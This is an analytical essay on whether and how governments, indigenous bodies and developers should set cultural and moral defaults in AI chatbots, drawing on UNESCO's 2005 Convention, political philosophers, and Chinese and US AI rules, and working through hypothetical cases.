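Cultural diversity can mean that countries differ from one another or that people within a country differ. A rule can increase one kind of diversity and reduce the other. Suppose two countries have equal populations. In country A, 80 percent of people think an aging father should move in with his child, and 20 percent favor a care home. In country B, the percentages are reversed.

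One measure of diversity within a country is the chance that two people picked at random disagree. If a share *p* holds one of two views, that chance is 2*p*(1 − *p*). When two countries of equal size split 80 to 20 in opposite directions, the chance within each is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32 percent. Their combined population is evenly split, so the chance there is 50 percent. The other 18 percentage points come from the difference between the countries.

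Now suppose both governments make chatbots give the local majority's advice, and half of each minority comes to agree with it. Or suppose one chatbot tells everybody in both countries that the father should move in, and a quarter of those who disagree change their minds.

| | Favor moving in, A | Favor moving in, B | Diversity within countries (average) | Diversity between countries | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
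| At the start | 80% | 20% | 32 | 18 | 50 |
| Local majority's advice | 90% | 10% | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| One worldwide default | 85% | 40% | 37 | 10 | 47 |

Under the national rules, the countries become more distinct, but each minority loses half its members. Under the worldwide default, the countries become more alike and overall diversity falls slightly, but the minority in country B doubles. The rates at which people change their minds are invented, and no experiment has shown chatbots changing people's family values on this scale. The example shows only that "more diversity" is not a clear goal until somebody says whether the diversity should be between countries or within them.

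UNESCO's 2005 Convention recognizes the cultures of both societies and the groups within them. Article 4 refers to expressions passed on "within and among groups and societies", and Article 2 requires equal respect for all cultures, including those of minorities and indigenous peoples. But the sovereign right to adopt cultural policies belongs to states. Minorities get only a weaker promise in Article 7, which requires governments to try to create good conditions for them.

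### The case for state protection

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor argues in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) that people form their identities in dialogue with others, so a society that shows people a demeaning picture of themselves can harm them. If a chatbot keeps treating life with one's parents as a failure to grow up, a young man in Chennai may start to see his own home life that way. Taylor also defends Quebec's efforts to preserve French, arguing that a liberal society may pursue a culture's survival as a common goal if it protects the fundamental rights of people who don't share that goal.

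Will Kymlicka starts from individual freedom. In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), he argues that people choose how to live from the options their culture makes available and meaningful, so losing that culture makes them less free. Kymlicka thinks liberals should accept some "external protections", which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, for example by stopping outsiders from buying up its land. He thinks they should reject "internal restrictions", such as bans on leaving the group's religion, which protect it from its own dissenters.

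His theory is mainly about minorities within states, so it is awkward to use in support of governments. Senegal is in something like a minority's position in the world market for AI. But its government represents the majority at home, so one rule could be both an external protection against a foreign developer and an internal restriction on Senegalese who think differently.

The sovereignty principle in Article 2 of the Convention gives states the task of speaking for a culture, for measures within their own territory. The practical argument for this is that governments can pass laws and raise taxes, and in a democracy voters can remove them, whereas people in Dakar cannot vote out the people who write an American developer's rule book. This argument is much weaker for governments that voters cannot remove.

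### Cultures as mixed and chosen

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who grew up in Ghana, doubts that there are separate cultures to protect. He argues in *Cosmopolitanism* (2006) that most traditions began as mixtures and that people use foreign works for their own purposes. One of his examples is a Zulu student who concluded from an American soap opera that he should be able to talk to his father as a friend. The student thought he had learned something, though a culture minister might say that foreign values had displaced local ones.

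The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argues in *Identity and Violence* (2006) that everybody belongs to many groups at once, through language, work, religion, politics and much else, and has to decide how much each one matters. He calls it "plural monoculturalism" when cultures exist side by side without mixing. A chatbot that gave Egyptians Egyptian advice and Swedes Swedish advice would be an example.

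Defenders of protection can reply that the mixing happens on unequal terms. Zulu students learn from American television far more often than American students learn from Zulu television. Choice also depends on what is available. If each Quebec family sensibly picks English for its children's careers, French could disappear even though hardly anyone wanted that. Appiah accepts helping people keep up a tradition they value but objects to trapping others in it. He criticized Taylor on this point because a policy of survival aims to produce future members of a culture who have not yet had any say. Taylor's side can answer that every school system shapes children before they can consent.

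Other critics worry more about the officials who would protect a culture. The Peruvian novelist Mario Vargas Llosa argued in *The Culture of Liberty* (2001) that the idea of a collective cultural identity endangers individual freedom. American objections to UNESCO's treaty rested partly on a similar fear of censorship. Defenders can point to public broadcasters, many of which have supported national culture for decades without taking government orders on programs. That works where courts and independent boards can resist a minister, but not every country has such courts and boards.

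A regional body may state values too broadly to settle specific questions, even if it seems a safer spokesman than a single government. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes the AI strategy released in 2024 by the African Union, which has 55 member countries. The strategy gives weight to African values such as Ubuntu, a concept that stresses people's ties to one another. It also lists "risks to African values" as a category of harm, which includes misinformation, damage to human rights and democracy, and the loss of native knowledge. Most Africans could probably agree on these concerns because they are so broad, but that breadth also means they don't settle a question such as whether a person's father should move in.

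The two camps are closer than they seem. Taylor's condition about fundamental rights and Kymlicka's rejection of internal restrictions exclude most of what the critics fear, and Appiah accepts help that people want. The fourth premise therefore holds for measures that give people more options, such as paying for Wolof training text, but fails when the state picks one side of a moral disagreement among its citizens and requires every chatbot to take it.

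### What Article 2 can stop

The Convention has its own safeguard against abuse. Under Article 2(1), no one may invoke it to infringe or limit the scope of human rights guaranteed by the Universal Declaration or international law. This covers companies and community leaders as well as governments. Article 5 also requires states to conform to recognized human rights instruments when they make cultural policy.

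Suppose a government orders chatbots to refuse all questions about divorce and defends the order as cultural protection. Article 2(1) removes one justification for the order but does not cancel the order itself. A national court or a trading partner can therefore disregard the Convention and ask whether the order violates freedom of information under other law.

Nobody can do much more with the clause than that. The Convention's dispute procedure is open only to states, so neither a woman who wants advice about divorce nor the developer can use it. Another government could complain on her behalf, but doing so would put some strain on diplomatic relations, and the result wouldn't be binding. The committee that oversees the Convention can only make recommendations. The woman would have to rely on her own country's courts, a regional human rights court if there is one, or a UN committee whose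 complaints procedure her government has accepted.

### Cultural rights belong to people

Human rights law is a better starting point for her. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (Kriebitz, Corrigan et al., 2025) traces cultural rights to Article 27 of the Universal Declaration and Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which give everyone a right to take part in cultural life. Communities also have a right to keep and pass on their heritage. Both rights have limits, because they must coexist with equality, non-discrimination and human dignity.

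The Convention reaffirms the rights of states, while cultural rights impose duties on states toward people. A citizen can therefore invoke these rights against a government that claims to defend her culture. The Covenant binds China, which has ratified it, but not the United States, which has only signed it.

Cultural rights also cover more of what chatbots do than the Convention does. In her United Nations report on AI and creativity, Xanthaki includes beliefs, religions, livelihoods and the meanings people give to their lives among the things these rights protect. Advice about an aging father probably isn't a cultural expression under Article 4 of the Convention, but it plainly concerns how a family lives by its beliefs.

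Xanthaki proposes an approach with seven parts. AI should serve human creativity rather than replace it. Developers should face penalties if they ignore cultural diversity. Systems should prevent and correct bias, and states should pay particular attention to groups such as children, minorities and people with disabilities. People whose data a developer uses should take part in decisions, with indigenous peoples giving free, prior and informed consent. Developers should assess the effects on human rights before releasing a model, and people should keep evaluating it afterward.

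The parts about participation and assessment are the most useful for value defaults, because they could reveal whom a default serves badly before millions of people use it. The penalties are riskier, because a developer would not know how much attention to diversity is enough, and a regulator could use such a vague duty to punish answers it disliked. Xanthaki warns of similar abuse elsewhere, when she writes that recommendation algorithms can become tools of censorship.

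Her evidence that AI makes culture more uniform comes largely from statements submitted by governments, organizations and researchers. The writing experiments in India and the United States also suggest this, though they support a narrower claim. She acknowledges that international law "does not have the teeth" for these problems.

### China's rule for the whole market

Two governments have already made rules about the values in AI systems. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require anyone who provides or uses such services to "adhere to the core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony, equality and the rule of law. The same article forbids content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so a developer may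 sell a different version abroad.

The rules took effect in August 2023 and remain part of China's framework for AI. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified this year, mainly because of labeling requirements and rules for particular sectors. By September, the authorities had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against over 49,000 accounts in a national campaign, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The regulator said the providers of Doubao, Qwen, Ernie Bot and other chatbots had tightened their review of training material and answers.

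The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. The penalties the regulator publicized involved, for example, face-swapping and sexually explicit chatbot characters. None of this shows how strictly officials apply socialist values to ordinary advice. Chinese models still answer survey questions about personal morality more like Americans than like Chinese people.

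A list of values this broad also leaves the decisions to whoever interprets it. "Harmony" could support telling a son to take in his father or telling the family to choose a care home to avoid a quarrel. Developers have to guess what officials will want, and the cautious response is to have their systems say less. People in China can't lawfully avoid this by switching to a competitor, because every public service has the same duty.

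### America's condition for federal purchases

President Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, July 23, 2025) tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful about facts and admit uncertainty. They must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier can meet the second principle by disclosing documents such as the model's instructions and test results. The order also states that the government should be "hesitant" to regulate models on the private market.

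Neutrality is hard to define, and the order's definition is not neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a dogma to keep out and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it objects to. Researchers study both, so a model that reports their findings truthfully might look ideological to an official. The order does give a real example of the problem it targets, an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings.

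The wording has since become milder. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) restated the neutrality principle that December without the reference to DEI. Agencies must ask suppliers for basic documents, such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and risks, and for a way to report biased answers. They may also ask whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules, which would cover changes made for the European Union as well as for China.

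The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much federal purchasing, went further after companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia criticized its draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgments (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Suppliers now have to make "reasonable efforts" to keep answers accurate. But the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors it chooses, and may suspend the model's use at any time. Although the standard is softer, these broad powers still give officials considerable influence.

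All of this is in force. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the GSA clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow. Harper reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) that a day later the Pentagon issued a memo calling compliance with the order mandatory and supplying contract templates. The budget office's guidance will lapse on December 11, 2027, unless the office's director extends it.

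A developer that rejects China's rule can't offer its chatbot to the Chinese public, while one that rejects the American condition loses federal contracts but can still sell the same model to everyone else. The American government is also choosing a tool for its own work, much as a church charity chooses the outlook of its own chatbot. That makes the condition far easier to justify than China's rule, although public agencies, unlike a charity, have to serve citizens of every political view.

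A purchasing condition can still affect other customers, because a developer may give everyone the version that federal officials prefer if keeping two versions costs more than changing one. The budget office's guidance lowers that risk by treating adjustable instructions and filters as relevant evidence, since a supplier can then configure a government version without retraining the model. Nobody has yet measured whether the order changed the answers that ordinary users get.

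### A government demands condemnation

Suppose a government requires every chatbot on its territory to condemn homosexuality. It can show that most citizens disapprove of homosexuality, that the country's major religions teach against it, and that foreign developers never consulted anyone there. On a simple view of cultural protection, the government would have a strong case.

Such a demand should still fail. A father who asks what to do after his son comes out as gay would receive the state's condemnation presented as advice, and so would a gay teenager asking about himself. The government is free to state its own opinion, but this demand would dictate somebody else's. Article 2(1) bars it from invoking the Convention to violate privacy, equality or freedom of information. The UN Human Rights Committee rejected a similar appeal to local morality in 1994, when it found that Tasmania's ban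 on sex between men breached the right to privacy. However, many of the governments most likely to make such a demand have not accepted the committee's complaints procedure, as Australia had.

The government does have some fair claims. A chatbot should describe the country's law accurately, especially because a gay user may be in danger without that information. It should also explain a religion's teaching faithfully to a believer who asks for it. Neither duty requires it to condemn anyone unprompted.

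A developer that refuses the demand may have to leave the country, which would also deprive gay users of a private source of information. It might do less harm if it stayed, declined to discuss the subject, and told users that the law forces it to decline. Which is better depends on what other sources people have, and outsiders could easily misjudge that.

### An indigenous people wants its own setting

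Suppose the Sámi Parliament in Norway asks developers for a setting that makes their AI systems answer in a Sámi language, draw on material the Parliament has approved and give weight to Sámi views on land and family. Developers should agree, because Sámi voters elect the Parliament, which gives it a better claim to speak for them than most bodies that speak for a culture. The setting would also add variety within Norway and take nothing from other Norwegians.

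The Parliament should also control the material. Xanthaki warns in her United Nations report that collecting more data about marginalized groups without their consent can take away their control over how others portray them. She points to a project at the Mila institute in Quebec that helps revive indigenous languages and uses only data that communities agree to share. In her earlier United Nations report on digital heritage (2025), she asks for real participation by "source and guardian communities".

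Control over a people's own stories and recordings does not extend to everything said about that people. A historian who disagrees with the Parliament should still be able to publish, and chatbots should still be able to cite her. Kymlicka's distinction also limits how the setting may work. The setting protects Sámi users from the pressure of a larger society if they can turn it on and off. But if the chatbot applied it automatically to everyone it took to be Sámi, it would impose the Sámi majority's views on a young woman who disagreed with her elders.

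Even an elected parliament can't represent all the differences among Sámi reindeer herders, fishing families and people who grew up in Oslo. The setting could include the name of the body that approved it and a description of the main disagreements. If Norway refused to support the project, the Sámi could not use the Convention's dispute procedure, because they are not a state.

### A migrant rejects the values of her country of origin

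A woman who moved from Egypt to Sweden, partly to get away from public opinion there, asks a chatbot in Arabic whether she should leave her husband. The chatbot infers from her language that she would want advice that fits Egyptian opinion.

The rival philosophers would probably agree in her case. Sen and Appiah would let her decide which of her ties matter, and Taylor considers it a form of harm when others assign someone the wrong identity. Egypt has no claim under the Convention, because the sovereignty principle covers only measures within a state's territory. Sweden has authority over services on its territory, but wanting newcomers to integrate would not entitle it to replace an Egyptian answer key with a Swedish one.

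She has not told the chatbot any of this. It should not guess her values from her language or name, but her origin may affect which facts she needs. She may need to know whether Egypt will recognize a Swedish divorce, especially if she has property or children there. The chatbot can ask about her ties to Egypt without assuming that she shares the views of the people she left.
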